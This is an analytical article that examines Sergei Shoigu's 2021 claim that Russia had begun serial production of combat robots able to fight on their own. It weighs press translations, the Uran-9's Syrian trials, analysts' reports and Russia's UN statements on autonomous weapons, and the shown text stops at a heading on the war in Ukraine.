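# Shoigu's 2021 claim that Russia had begun serial production of autonomous combat robots

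## What did Shoigu say, and how was it reported?

On 21 May 2021 Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, announced that the country had begun serial production of combat robots able to fight on their own. "Combat robot" (*boevoi robot*) is the usual Russian term for an unmanned military machine, whether or not a human operator steers it. Russia had tested such machines for years, some of them in Syria. Shoigu was now claiming both that factories had moved from prototypes to serial production and that the robots could fight without a person directing them, and either claim could be true without the other.

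### The speech and its translations

Shoigu gave a public lecture at New Knowledge, an educational forum held in several Russian cities from 20 to 22 May. The audience was a general one that would not have expected contract figures or technical definitions. *'Weapons of the future'* (2021), published on the English-language site of the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that he also talked about laser weapons, a better-educated mobilisation reserve, and Syria, where combat had exposed flaws in some Russian weapons. He said the army had since dropped about a dozen and a half systems.

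The fullest English text of Shoigu's remarks on robots is on bm.ge, a Georgian business site that reproduced a dispatch by TASS, the Russian state news agency. "The serial production of combat robots has begun," Shoigu said. He said they were no longer just experimental machines but robots that could appear in science-fiction films, "as they are capable of fighting on their own". He then also mentioned "tomorrow's weapons", and said large-scale work on them was under way.

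*Машина против человека* ("Machine against man"; Lipova, 2021), a survey of the debate on autonomous weapons in a Moscow State University journal, gives part of the Russian wording. Citing the state agency RIA Novosti, it quotes Shoigu as speaking of "не просто экспериментальных образцов, а роботов" ("not just experimental samples, but robots"). Lipova then adds, outside the quotation marks, that these robots can fight *samostoyatelno*, an everyday adverb meaning "independently" or "by oneself". Russian specialists on autonomous weapons, including Lipova, use a different word, *avtonomnyi*. The phrase "on their own" in TASS's English version suggests that Shoigu did say *samostoyatelno*. If so, he said that the robots fight by themselves without committing himself to any technical sense of autonomy, and he left open whether they merely drove themselves, or also found targets, or also decided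 when to fire.

The Turkish agency Anadolu translated the sentence differently. In its version, which Yeni Şafak carried on 22 May, the robots can be shown in science fiction films "when they are able to fight autonomously". An English reader could take this to mean that the robots will deserve a place in the films once they can fight alone, which they perhaps cannot do yet. That reading would make Shoigu's claim more modest, but the other versions do not support it. TASS has "as", RT has "since", and Lipova's paraphrase puts the ability in the present tense. Even Yeni Şafak's summary line describes the robots as already capable of fighting autonomously. The "when" is more likely a translation error than a qualification by Shoigu.

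### What the press added

Both RT and Anadolu used "mass production" in their headlines, while RIA's headline, which Lipova cites, used "serial combat robots". Serial production means repeatedly manufacturing an approved design rather than building prototypes, and the series may be small: twenty vehicles would qualify. Mass production means continuous output in large quantities. Readers of the English headlines might well have imagined thousands of machines, but the phrase that TASS translated could describe a few dozen.

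Some reports also added artificial intelligence. RT took Shoigu's remark about the weapons of the future to refer to "war robots equipped with artificial intelligence", and wrote that these machines "are said to be" able to assess a combat situation independently, without naming a source. The TASS text that bm.ge reproduced does not mention artificial intelligence, and its use of the word "also" suggests that Shoigu was distinguishing the weapons of the future from the robots already in production. Al Jundi, an Emirati military magazine, went further than RT and described robots "equipped with artificial intelligence" that fight "without human intervention".

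Some evidence suggests that Shoigu himself saw the matter differently. Vladimir Karnozov, in the *Asia Pacific Defence Reporter*, covered the minister's address to army officers at Nakhabino, outside Moscow, where a ministry-owned company specialises in remotely controlled vehicles. Karnozov summarised the key message as being that serial production had begun in the belief that artificial intelligence would considerably expand the robots' capabilities in the not-so-distant future. On that account, the robots in production did not yet have this artificial intelligence.

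RT noted that Shoigu named no specific weapon, then gave its own examples, ranging from the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, to the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Lipova reports that Shoigu also spoke of preparations for the army's first robot unit, with 20 machines, and Al Jundi gives the same figure. Six weeks earlier, on 9 April, TASS had carried a ministry announcement of a first unit with 20 Uran-9 combat vehicles. The match makes the Uran-9 the most likely subject of the speech, but this is an inference.

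### From remote control to autonomy

Much of the confusion comes from the word "robot". *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the United States Army, traces the use of robots in combat back to at least the Second World War, so it must count machines that a person steers from a distance. Russian officials use the word in the same way. In August 2014 a Defence Ministry spokesman promised that robots would guard Russia's intercontinental missile sites by 2020. These were 900-kilogram vehicles with a heavy machine gun, which the spokesman described as a "remote-controlled firing system" (*Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020*, The Moscow Times, 2014).

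In the simplest arrangement, remote control, a human operator drives the machine and fires its weapons over a communications link. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system follows a script written in advance for a task with a defined beginning and end, so its behaviour is fairly predictable. An autonomous system performs functions that a person would ordinarily perform, but without detailed rules for each step, so it is harder to predict. Artificial intelligence is a family of techniques that can increase either automation or autonomy. Nadibaidze uses "autonomous weapon" to mean one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

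Real machines combine these arrangements. A vehicle may follow a route by itself but wait for a soldier to open fire, so it has some autonomy in movement and none in the use of force. For this reason, specialists often classify weapons by the human's role. Lipova uses the standard scheme, in which a human is "in the loop" and takes part in the decision, "on the loop" and supervises the weapon, or "out of the loop" altogether. Lipova gives the example of the Samsung SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that can recognise an intruder and take aim, but needs an operator to confirm the shot. Even this may be a weak safeguard. Lipova cites the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argues that operators short of time mostly accept what the computer recommends and suppress their own doubts.

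The Russian military had no settled vocabulary for autonomous combat robots. Panamareva, Antropov and Khusnutdinov, writing from the ministry's technology centre, Era, said in *Классификация робототехнических комплексов военного назначения* ("Classification of military robotic systems", 2022) that nobody had yet developed a clear system for classifying military robots. The ministry's working definition of an "autonomous weapons system", which Nadibaidze reproduces, covers unmanned military equipment other than munitions, whether it works autonomously, by remote control or by a mix of the two. A vehicle that an operator controlled throughout could meet this definition. So when Shoigu spoke of robots fighting on their own, he did not necessarily mean, in his ministry's terminology, that they had no operator. Nadibaidze writes that most Russian unmanned vehicles were still in development and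 that those in use remained remotely operated.

### Earlier promises

Shoigu had been less positive about Russian robots in June 2013, about seven months after becoming defence minister. He told a ministry conference call that the drones, ground robots and unmanned submersibles Russian firms were developing for the military were "inferior to their foreign equivalents", according to The Moscow Times' *Domestic Weapons "Inferior"* (2013). He also complained of frequent delays by the defence industry.

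In response, the ministry adopted a concept in 2014 for the use of military robots until 2030, along with a development programme known as Robotizatsiya-2025. The programme aimed to make 30% of combat power robotic by 2025. Nadibaidze glosses this as "robotized, or partially or fully autonomous", which leaves it unclear what would count. If a remote-controlled vehicle is robotic, the ministry could approach the target without any progress on autonomy. It was also unclear how to measure a percentage of combat power. Still, the target gave the ministry a deadline, and most of the time allowed had passed by the New Knowledge speech.

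On 15 March 2018, Shoigu said that combat robots were near the end of their state and field trials and that he hoped serial production would start that year. He was speaking at a forum called "Russia – the Country of Possibilities", where a participant had asked whether remote-controlled vehicles might soon do the fighting, with humans reduced to operators and coordinators. According to TASS's *Combat robots for Russian troops to go into serial production this year* (2018), he replied, "Why in the near future?" and said this was already happening, citing the army's increase from 160 drones to almost 1,800 in several years. Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018) also reports the 2018 goal, and both agencies add his remark that mine-clearing robots were already in serial production. Producing those robots would not have met his goal for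 combat robots.

The exchange helps in interpreting the later speech because the question was about remote control and Shoigu accepted its terms. The next day, Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, wrote in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* (2018) that "true battlefield autonomy" for ground vehicles was "proving elusive", and that the government was therefore concentrating on systems with a human in the loop. Bendett goes slightly too far in attributing the phrase "remote-controlled" to Shoigu, since in both agency reports it belongs to the questioner, but his conclusion is still sound. Between 2018 and 2021, Shoigu went from hoping for serial production to announcing it, about two and a half years after the end of the year he had named. The original promise did not include the ability to fight alone.

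### Why announce it?

Nadibaidze places the May 2021 statement in a run of similar announcements that year and gives several reasons why they suited the ministry. Russia had a practical reason to modernise with machines that can stand in for soldiers, because it has a very long border to patrol, a shrinking pool of military personnel and a defence budget well below those of the United States and China. In February 2021 Shoigu had also declared that the ministry had met President Putin's 2012 goal of modernising 70% of military equipment, and had named artificial intelligence in military hardware as the next objective. The ministry had yet to show results on that objective, and robots in serial production were an early one. Shoigu also had a personal interest, since he chaired the ministry's commission on military robots.

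Prestige also mattered. Nadibaidze argues that Russian leaders see mastery of artificial intelligence as proof that the country is a great power, as the space programme and nuclear weapons were before it. Putin had declared 2021 the Year of Science and Technology, and in May the authorities issued postage stamps showing four Russian robots, including the experimental ground vehicle Marker. Shoigu's lecture at an educational forum that month was a natural place to promote Russian robots further.

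The remaining motives are exports and rivalry with the United States. Nadibaidze quotes Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, who had called combat robots "a promising export product" and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. Foreign buyers are more likely to be interested in a machine that is in serial production for the Russian army. But foreign diplomats also heard the claim, which was hard to reconcile with Russia's position at the United Nations, where its delegates maintained that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

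This is an interpretation of speeches, official documents and press reports, and it cannot establish what Shoigu was thinking on 21 May. His claim could be true even if he had a motive to boast, but such a motive makes his word alone weak evidence, particularly on autonomy, where he offered the audience no trial, demonstration or named machine.

Shoigu made the comparison with films more than once. In the New Knowledge speech he also applied it to lasers, which he said had been "merely fiction some 20 years ago". He repeated it on Friday 6 August 2021, when he met workers at the Krasmash plant in Krasnoyarsk. Interfax's *Drones, combat robots evolve into serious weapon* reports him saying that a decade earlier people could see combat robots only in science-fiction films, and that they were now "a new reality". He was speaking about training, and said the armed forces had launched more than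 300 new programmes to prepare specialists in robotics because the new equipment needed people to service, repair and operate it.

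## Which robots was Russia building, and how many?

Shoigu did not name a model. Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021) write in *Advanced military technology in Russia*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that military experts debated which systems he might have meant. The paper lists more than a dozen ground robots and a similar number of drones and unmanned submersibles. The best evidence that he meant the Uran-9 is what he did in the weeks before the speech.

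### The visit to Nakhabino

On 9 April 2021 Shoigu inspected the 766th Production and Technological Enterprise in Nakhabino, which makes the Uran-9. The firm belongs to the Defence Ministry but is controlled by the arms maker Kalashnikov, according to Way (2019), in *Uran-9 Combat Robots began to enter into service in the Armed Forces*. TASS's *Russia’s top brass to continue work on expanding family of combat robots* describes its speciality as a modular tracked chassis that can be made into remote-controlled vehicles for anything from combat to logistics. The officers met in a company hangar beside a line of its products, of which Karnozov mentions three: the Uran-6, which clears mines, the Uran-14, which fights fires, and the Uran-9, the only one of the three with weapons.

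During the visit, Vasily Tonkoshurov, chief of the army's main staff, told Shoigu about the planned unit of 20 Uran-9 vehicles. TASS's *Russian Army to set up first military unit armed with strike robots* adds that the ministry was setting up an experimental unit at one of its research centres to work out how squads should use the machines and later to train operators for ordinary units. Until then, the army had used Uran-9s only as separate systems.

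Shoigu's later remarks also fit the Uran-9. On 26 August, at an arms fair outside Moscow, he said on the ministry's television channel that "there are already dozens of combat strike robots" and that their weapons worked at up to 5 km. TASS's *Strike robots to participate in Zapad-2021 Russia-Belarus joint strategic drills* (2021) reports that he promised viewers they would see the robots at that autumn's exercise, "and not just one or two". During the exercise, the ministry said that Uran-9s had hit targets 3 to 5 km away.

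### The other candidates

The Uran-6 and Uran-14 were also in production. According to Army Recognition's *Russian Corps of Engineers to get Uran-6 and Uran-14 robots* (2021), the engineering troops had received 15 Uran-6s and seven Uran-14s, and expected another 20 Uran-6s and 17 Uran-14s during 2021. But neither robot carries weapons, and Shoigu had already said in March 2018 that mine-clearing robots were in serial production, so he is unlikely to have presented them as new three years later.

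Most of the armed alternatives were less advanced than the Uran-9. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Forming First Robotic Military Units* (April 2021) describes the Nerekhta, Soratnik, Udar, Shturm and Marker as experimental models. Bendett's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* lists all five, plus the Platforma-M and Kungas, among the prototypes that the ministry fielded and tested before February 2022.

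| Robot | What it was | Status in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerekhta | About 1 tonne, with a heavy machine gun and a grenade launcher | Took part in exercises; entry into service planned for 2022 |
| Platforma-M | Light vehicle with a machine gun or grenade launcher, and rocket-propelled grenades or anti-tank missiles | Took part in exercises |
| Soratnik | 7-tonne combat vehicle | In development |
| Udar | 19 tonnes, on the chassis of the BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicle | Experimental |
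| Shturm | Group of heavy vehicles for urban combat, on the chassis of the T-72 tank | Prototype ordered in August |
| Kungas | Set of ground robots intended to work as a swarm | Concept under test |

The August contract for the Shturm covered a prototype, according to Cranny-Evans (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes. Chatham House calls it an acquisition contract, which might suggest that production was close. Under the original plan, eight people in one tank would control four unmanned tanks, or two people for each robot. The Platforma-M is harder to exclude, since the Kornet missiles it can carry would also match the 5 km range, but it does not explain the figure of 20 machines.

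Shoigu could also have meant aerial drones. Russia was buying armed ones by then. Janes reported that, according to a deputy minister, the forces had received their first reconnaissance and strike drones, the Inokhodets and the Forpost, in 2020. The Inokhodets is the ministry's name for the Orion, which Chatham House describes as the first combat drone in official Russian service. In February 2021 the state arms group Rostec announced that it had tested two loitering munitions, the Kub and the Lancet, in Syria. A loitering munition circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Rostec planned groups of Lancets that would detect an intruder and attack it. "Fighting on their own" would describe such a weapon better than it describes a vehicle with an operator, though the army had yet to acquire the Lancet.

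Shoigu did not always separate the categories either, as his mention of drone numbers in March 2018 showed. But in August 2021 he discussed strike robots together with mine-clearing robots, then turned to unmanned aircraft as one of "the next issues". This and the planned 20-machine unit make it more likely that he meant a ground vehicle in May, though he may have meant drones or several kinds of machine.

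### The Uran-9

The Uran-9 is large for a ground robot. Fediushko (2019), in *Russia to export armed ground robots*, gives its weight as about 12 tonnes and describes a lightly armoured hull with a 300-horsepower diesel-electric drive. Douro (2021), in *Dull, Dirty, Not Necessarily Dangerous*, gives 10 to 12 tonnes. Eurasia Daily Monitor's figure of two tonnes is far lower and probably a mistake.

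Its main weapon is a 30 mm automatic cannon, with a 7.62 mm machine gun beside it. The turret also has launchers for up to four Ataka anti-tank guided missiles and for Shmel-M rockets, whose thermobaric warheads kill mainly by blast and heat. Russian terminology classes these rockets as flamethrowers. Crews can swap missiles for rockets, and a caption by the analyst Rob Lee, which the EurAsian Times reproduced, lists the options as four Atakas, twelve Shmels, or two Atakas and six Shmels. This is roughly the armament of an infantry fighting vehicle. The vehicle finds targets with infrared cameras and a laser rangefinder, and the newspaper Izvestia, which Douro cites, also mentions radar.

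The army buys the Uran-9 in sets of four combat vehicles and one command post on a KamAZ truck, so the "five systems" in the April announcement are 20 robots and five trucks. One person can operate a vehicle from the truck or from a small backpack station, according to Army Recognition, and the vehicle can also drive itself along a preset route.

Sources differ on how far away the operator can be. Fediushko gives up to 3 km and Chatham House up to 4 km. In the September 2021 exercise the distance was apparently 1.5 km, over a radio link that needed a clear line of sight. Military Technology (2021) doubted that this distance would be enough to keep the operators alive. Soldiers in a truck 1.5 km behind the robot are safer than they would be inside the vehicle, but they are still vulnerable, particularly to artillery.

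### Counting the vehicles

By the manufacturer's account, serial production began before May 2021. In January 2019 Kalashnikov's general director, Vladimir Dmitriev, said that the army had adopted the Uran-9 and that the first production order was almost complete. Keller (2019), in *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway*, reported the news with open disbelief, because the robot had performed badly in trials in Syria. Military Periscope (2019) also reported that the "first series lot" was nearing completion. Neither source gives the size of the order.

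Later statements by the army are hard to reconcile with Dmitriev's. Fediushko wrote in mid-2019 that there was still no official confirmation that the army had adopted the robot. In 2020 General Oleg Salyukov, commander of the Ground Forces, said that state trials of an improved Uran-9 would finish that year, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Uran-9 combat UGV to complete trials in 2020* (2020). One plausible explanation is that Kalashnikov built a first batch, the engineers changed the design after Syria, and the army approved the new version only after the 2020 trials, in which case Shoigu was announcing production of the corrected vehicle. No official said so, however, and Dmitriev may simply have spoken too early.

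The 2021 deliveries are better documented, but the reports do not quite agree. *Extensive Trials During ZAPAD-21*, a second article by Douro (2021), reports that five sets, or 20 vehicles, reached the ministry in April. MilitaryLeak, a less authoritative site, describes the April vehicles as "another batch" of five sets, ready for delivery, after a January delivery of five sets and two single robots. Army Recognition also reports a new batch of 20 following a first batch of 20. If these were separate batches, the total is 20 + 20 + 2, or 42. If the January and April reports describe the same vehicles at different stages, the total is 20 or slightly more. The unknown number from the 2019 order would add to either figure, unless those vehicles were the ones delivered in January.

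Shoigu's "dozens" in August fits the higher total better but does not confirm it. The usual Russian word for "dozens", *desyatki*, literally means "tens", and a Russian speaker could just about use it for 20 vehicles. He also said "combat strike robots" without naming a type, so he may have been counting Nerekhtas and others as well.

A much larger figure, 342 Uran-9s by mid-December 2022, circulates online without a source, alongside a remark about increases in Putin's military budget. An older copy of Wikipedia's *Uran-9* article gives "at least 20". To get from 42 to 342, the factory would have needed to build fifteen more batches of 20 in about twenty months, when the army had not yet decided how many it wanted. The figure should be disregarded unless evidence for it emerges.

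### Serial production, but not mass production

The army first used the Uran-9 in a defensive position during drills in the Volga area in late August, according to TASS's *Troops use Uran-9 combat robots for first time in Volga area drills* (2021). Two weeks later, in September, Russia held a large exercise with Belarus, Zapad-2021. The ministry announced that Uran-9s and Nerekhtas had operated as part of regular formations for the first time. TASS reported that the Uran-9s fired from among the defending troops and covered moving infantry, while the Nerekhtas did reconnaissance and gave fire support.

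This was a modest step beyond testing robots by themselves. Bendett writes that the drills of this period involved "very small" numbers of ground robots, and Military Technology notes that much of the tactical training at Zapad is scripted and rehearsed. The ministry may also have had limited ambitions for the Uran-9. Before the exercise, Izvestia described a plan to use it behind the lines to guard warehouses, communication centres and command posts against raiders and small drones, and said its place in the army would depend on how well it performed.

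More than four months after Shoigu announced serial production, the army had not decided how many Uran-9s, its main combat robot, it needed or exactly how it would use them. On 1 October 2021, Salyukov told the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that the Ground Forces would accept the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta into service during 2022 and put them through "experimental military service". The ministry would decide how many to buy only after that, according to Cranny-Evans (2021), writing for Janes. Bendett told Janes that the ministry was discussing whether the Uran-9 might be fully expendable in combat, and that it would have to find a role in which losing such an expensive vehicle would not hurt the budget.

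Shoigu's claim of serial production holds up in a narrow sense if he meant the Uran-9. The robot had completed its trials in 2020 and the factory was delivering it in uniform sets, which is enough for serial production. Armies often buy a small series before committing to a large one, a stage the United States formally calls low-rate initial production. Shoigu did not mention how small and provisional the series was.

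Bendett was harsher in 2024, writing that Russia had produced and tested all its pre-war ground robots "in very small numbers", many of them as single prototypes, so that only a few units learned to handle them. The Uran-9 had clearly got past the single prototype, but 20 or even 42 vehicles is a very small number for an army of Russia's size. By the deputy minister's count in Janes, Russian forces received more than 1,500 land platforms in 2020 alone, and 42 Uran-9s would equal less than 3% of that total.

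The RT and Anadolu headlines were therefore wrong to call this "mass production". Russian ground robots reached that scale only during the war in Ukraine, and with different machines. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) dates the first mass-produced Russian designs to 2024. According to UNITED24 Media, analysts at StateWatch date even serial production to 2024–2026, which is too late if a series of 20 counts as serial production. Both outlets are Ukrainian and have little reason to flatter Russian industry, but the Russian government's own figures also point to a change of scale. According to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*, Shoigu's successor, Andrei Belousov, said that the forces had received "several hundred" unmanned ground systems in 2024 and that the plan for 2025 was about ten times as many.

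## Could any of these robots fight on their own?

Some of the best evidence comes from the Defence Ministry's own staff, who tested the Uran-9 in Syria and found that it could barely fight even with an operator.

### The trials in Syria

In April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, reported on the trials at a conference in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* lists his findings. Among low buildings, operators could control the vehicle from an average of only 300 to 500 metres away. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The 30 mm cannon fired late six times and failed completely once. The vehicle could fire only when stationary, because neither its weapons nor its sights were stabilised. The running gear was also unreliable,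 and crews often had to repair it in the field.

The designers intended a control range of 3 km, or up to 6 km for a group of vehicles, according to Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*. In built-up areas, the Uran-9 managed between a tenth and a sixth of the intended 3 km. An operator 300 metres behind the robot is within range of many of the weapons aimed at it, which defeats much of the purpose of removing the crew. The 19 losses of control are harder to judge because neither account gives the number of missions or hours over which they occurred.

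Bendett added the caveat "if true", and a conference talk is less complete than a full test record. But Anisimov worked for the ministry that was buying the vehicle, so he had little reason to make it look worse than it was. An earlier test video also partly supports him. Bendett noticed that the Uran-9 fired its machine gun on the move but its cannon only when standing still, so Anisimov's remark about firing may apply mainly to the cannon.

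The sensor faults matter most for autonomy. The cameras could identify targets no more than 2 km away. A separate optical device, meant to detect the enemy's sights and observation equipment, missed them and often gave false signals from objects on the ground and in the air. A human operator can check a false signal and dismiss it, but a robot that chose its own targets would have to do this by itself, and could shoot at the wrong thing if it made a mistake.

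Anisimov listed low autonomy, short communication range and the difficulty of telling friend from foe as problems for developers of ground robots everywhere, not only for the Uran-9. According to Bendett's summary of the talk, he expected it to be another 10 to 15 years, or at least 2028, before unmanned systems could take an effective part in combat. He suggested that until then they be used once, against fixed and well-defended positions, with repair crews nearby. He said they should fight alongside other troops and "never on their own", since a breakdown could endanger the mission. He meant without other troops, while Shoigu presumably meant without an operator, but Anisimov's advice was still much more cautious than the minister's claim three years later.

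### Why a lost link matters

A remotely controlled vehicle sends pictures to its operator, who decides what to do and sends commands back. If the link fails, the operator can no longer see what is happening, drive the vehicle or fire its gun, even if the vehicle is undamaged. At best, it can stop or follow a simple instruction that its crew stored beforehand, such as driving back the way it came.

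An autonomous vehicle interprets its sensor data and chooses its next action on board, so it can continue without a link to its operator. Its designers might still choose to make it stop when contact is lost, because nobody could then call it off. Bendett wrote that the losses of control in Syria made the Uran-9 "practically useless on the battlefield", which would not follow if the vehicle had been able to keep fighting by itself.

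In April 2021, the month before Shoigu's speech, Eurasia Daily Monitor, a publication of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, wrote that Russian ground robots still depended on radio, whereas American developers used both radio and fibre-optic cable. Trees, terrain and buildings could block the signal, and bad weather could interrupt it. The robots were also "highly vulnerable" to electronic warfare, which includes jamming, so an enemy could disable one by drowning out its radio signal.

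In January 2022 Nadibaidze wrote that the Uran-9's developers were "currently trying to correct" its failures in Syria, citing a Russian newspaper article from September 2018, but did not say which faults they had fixed. The results from the Zapad-2021 exercise looked better than those from Syria. The apparent control distance of 1.5 km was three to five times as long, but the link still needed a clear line of sight, so easier terrain may explain the difference. The ministry said the robots also hit targets well beyond 2 km, the farthest the cameras could identify anything in Syria. Either the engineers had improved the cameras, or the crews already knew where the targets were, which is quite possible in a rehearsed exercise.

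In any case, a stronger link and better cameras make a remotely controlled vehicle more useful without making it autonomous.

### What the analysts concluded

In an April 2021 interview for Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia’s Robot Army*, Bendett said that all Russian ground robots and drones operated with "constant human supervision". That could include watching a machine that acts by itself and stepping in only if something goes wrong. For the Uran-9, however, he said that all the public test data still showed an operator directing it, although people routinely described it as able to drive to a target that a human had chosen and destroy it. Secret tests could have gone further, but the ministry was keen to publicise its robots and would have had good reason to show them.

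Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a report for the Pentagon by CNA, an American research organisation. They wrote that Russia was experimenting with the technology but did not appear able to produce the fully autonomous military vehicles that its Advanced Research Foundation envisaged. The foundation is the Russian counterpart of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

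The same report divides autonomy into seven abilities, such as sensing, interpreting information and adapting, and gives a leading Russian example of each. The examples include a fighter jet's computer, an underwater survey robot, a dredging project and software for testing turbines. The only ground combat vehicle among them is the experimental Marker. The absence of the Uran-9 suggests that it could not fight on its own.

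The CNA report is dated 12 May 2021, nine days before Shoigu's speech, so neither it nor Bendett's interview can be a response to him. The Chatham House paper by Bendett and colleagues came out in September, but its assessment of autonomy also concerns the Russian programme in general. It describes practically all Russian drones in service as remote-controlled, and autonomous ground combat vehicles as something the ministry and its experts were planning for "eventual" use. The planned vehicles would find their own way over unfamiliar ground and act against assigned targets. The paper's source for this is a Telegram post by the Russian commentator Viktor Murakhovsky, dated a week after the speech. If Murakhovsky was still describing a future capability then, he had not taken Shoigu to mean that it already existed.

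Of these analysts, Nadibaidze deals most directly with Shoigu's sentence. On 3 June 2021, thirteen days after the speech, Nadibaidze published a post for the AutoNorms research project on whether Russia's official discourse on human control was changing. The January 2022 report paraphrases the speech as a claim that the robots could "conduct war autonomously". It does not check the claim against a particular machine, but its general finding is that the robots in use were still remotely operated.

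These four assessments are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate investigations would be. Bendett gave the interview and co-wrote both the CNA and the Chatham House reports, and Nadibaidze cites the Chatham House chapter on robotics for the statement about remote operation. All four assessments relied on public sources. Anisimov's evidence is more valuable because he had access to trial results, although these were three years old by the time of the speech.

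### The best case for Shoigu

There is some evidence on the other side, but weighing it requires knowing how much a machine must do by itself to count as autonomous. A United States Defense Department directive, which Edmonds and colleagues quote, defines an autonomous weapon much as Nadibaidze does, as one that can select and attack targets without further human input. It also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Neither definition depends on whether the machine can drive itself.

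Nadibaidze writes that the Uran-9 "can operate both by remote control and autonomously", which seems to support Shoigu, but without citing a source or explaining what the vehicle does in its autonomous mode. Army Recognition had described only an ability to drive along a preset route, which is fairly simple automation and would not let the robot find an enemy. Even in the more generous description that Bendett mentioned, a person chooses the target before the Uran-9 drives to it and destroys it, so the vehicle would be semi-autonomous at most.

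The Marker is a better example of autonomy. The Advanced Research Foundation was developing it with Android Technology, maker of the humanoid robot Fedor, to test machine vision, navigation and control of several robots at once. It could carry a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and grenade launchers, and a soldier could point out a target to it with his own weapon. In October 2021 the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the Marker had patrolled the Vostochny space launch site in Russia's Far East fully autonomously. According to Nadibaidze, it used computer vision and other sensors to avoid every obstacle.

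If the report is accurate, the Marker could go round obstacles on its own, which nobody had publicly shown the Uran-9 doing. But a robot can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, whereas to choose a target it must distinguish an enemy soldier from a civilian or a soldier of its own side, and perhaps from one who is trying to surrender. Nadibaidze's account of the patrol mentions no targets.

The plans for the Marker also kept a human in that role, at least at first. Bendett described them at an event held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020). The operator would designate the target, and the robot would work out how to reach it and which weapon to use. The developers wanted the Marker to become a fully autonomous weapon later. In 2021 it was still a test bed, and the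 report of the patrol appeared five months after Shoigu said serial production had begun.

A second experiment came closer to what Shoigu described. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in August 2021 that a drone had found a target and sent its coordinates to a ground vehicle, which would then decide whether to attack. The operator could watch through the machines' cameras, and on this description was "on the loop", supervising the decision rather than making it. Nadibaidze, who retells the story, does not name the vehicle or mention whether it fired. This is the strongest evidence for Shoigu's claim, but it is one newspaper's account of an experiment and is not evidence about the vehicles the factory was delivering.

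Some Russian weapons outside the robot programme may have had more autonomy than the robots did. Edmonds and colleagues describe the POM-3, a landmine that Russia was developing and had possibly already fielded. Its seismic sensor picks up footsteps, and if it detects a threat within range, the mine throws a warhead into the air and detonates it. The head of the institute that developed the mine claimed that it could tell a soldier from a civilian by the way they walk, but Edmonds and colleagues are unsure how it could do this reliably. Because nobody approves the explosion, the POM-3 fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon better than the Uran-9 does. Russia could therefore build a weapon that attacks without an operator, at least if the weapon stays in one place and waits. But a landmine is very different from the science-fiction robots that Shoigu's listeners would have pictured,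 and a vehicle that moves through a town and fires a cannon needs far better judgement.

Shoigu's claim could still be defended using his ministry's own working definition of an autonomous weapons system, which is broad enough to include a Uran-9 even if a soldier drives it and fires every shot. Because the definition excludes munitions, it leaves out the POM-3, which needs no operator, and probably loitering munitions such as the Lancet. The military's vocabulary was unsettled, so Shoigu may not have been using this definition. Even if he was, it would only justify the label "autonomous". He told a general audience that the robots could fight on their own, and a robot controlled by an operator at a panel does not do that in any ordinary sense of the words.

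### What Russia told the United Nations

Russian diplomats were meanwhile describing autonomous weapons as a technology of the future. In the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the main forum for the subject, Russia opposed a ban and any other new rules, partly on the grounds that there was nothing yet to regulate. In August 2018, The Moscow Times (2018) reported, an unnamed Foreign Ministry official told the newspaper Kommersant that the technology "doesn't have operational models yet". The official considered existing international law sufficient.

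Nadibaidze contrasts Shoigu's speech with Russia's diplomatic position that no autonomous weapons existed, and calls the difference "an interesting contradiction" between what Russia told foreign and domestic audiences. The dates weaken the contradiction a little. Nadibaidze describes the diplomatic position in the present tense in January 2022, but the source is the 2018 Kommersant article, and Russia could in principle have built its first autonomous weapon between that article and Shoigu's 2021 claim. The position itself was also disputable by 2021. In March of that year, a report to the UN Security Council suggested that a Turkish loitering munition, the Kargu-2, had been set to attack autonomously in Libya, although it remains unclear whether it did so.

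The two positions are compatible if Shoigu was speaking loosely about remotely controlled vehicles. At the United Nations, Russia wanted to discuss only "fully autonomous" systems, a much narrower category than the one its Defence Ministry defines. That narrower category excludes a Uran-9 with an operator. If Shoigu meant what he appeared to say, however, Russia was promoting to its own public a type of weapon that its diplomats did not admit to having.

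Russia also assured the other delegations that it did "not doubt the necessity of maintaining human control over the machine". But in a September 2021 presentation, its delegation argued that artificial intelligence and machine vision were better at solving operational problems. It also maintained that future autonomous weapons could avoid some of the mistakes human operators make. Bendett and colleagues found that the Defence Ministry likewise promised human control over its current robots while hoping for full autonomy later.

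Nadibaidze concludes that Russia's politicians, diplomats and soldiers were still debating how far autonomy should go. That is plausible, but Shoigu and the diplomats were addressing different audiences, which may explain their conflicting statements just as well. Shoigu had reasons to boast, while diplomats resisting new rules had an incentive to play down what Russian robots could do, since it is harder to argue for banning a weapon that does not exist. Neither statement is strong evidence by itself, but for the Uran-9, the trials in Syria and later public tests fit the diplomats' account much better than Shoigu's.

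## What happened to these robots in the war in Ukraine?

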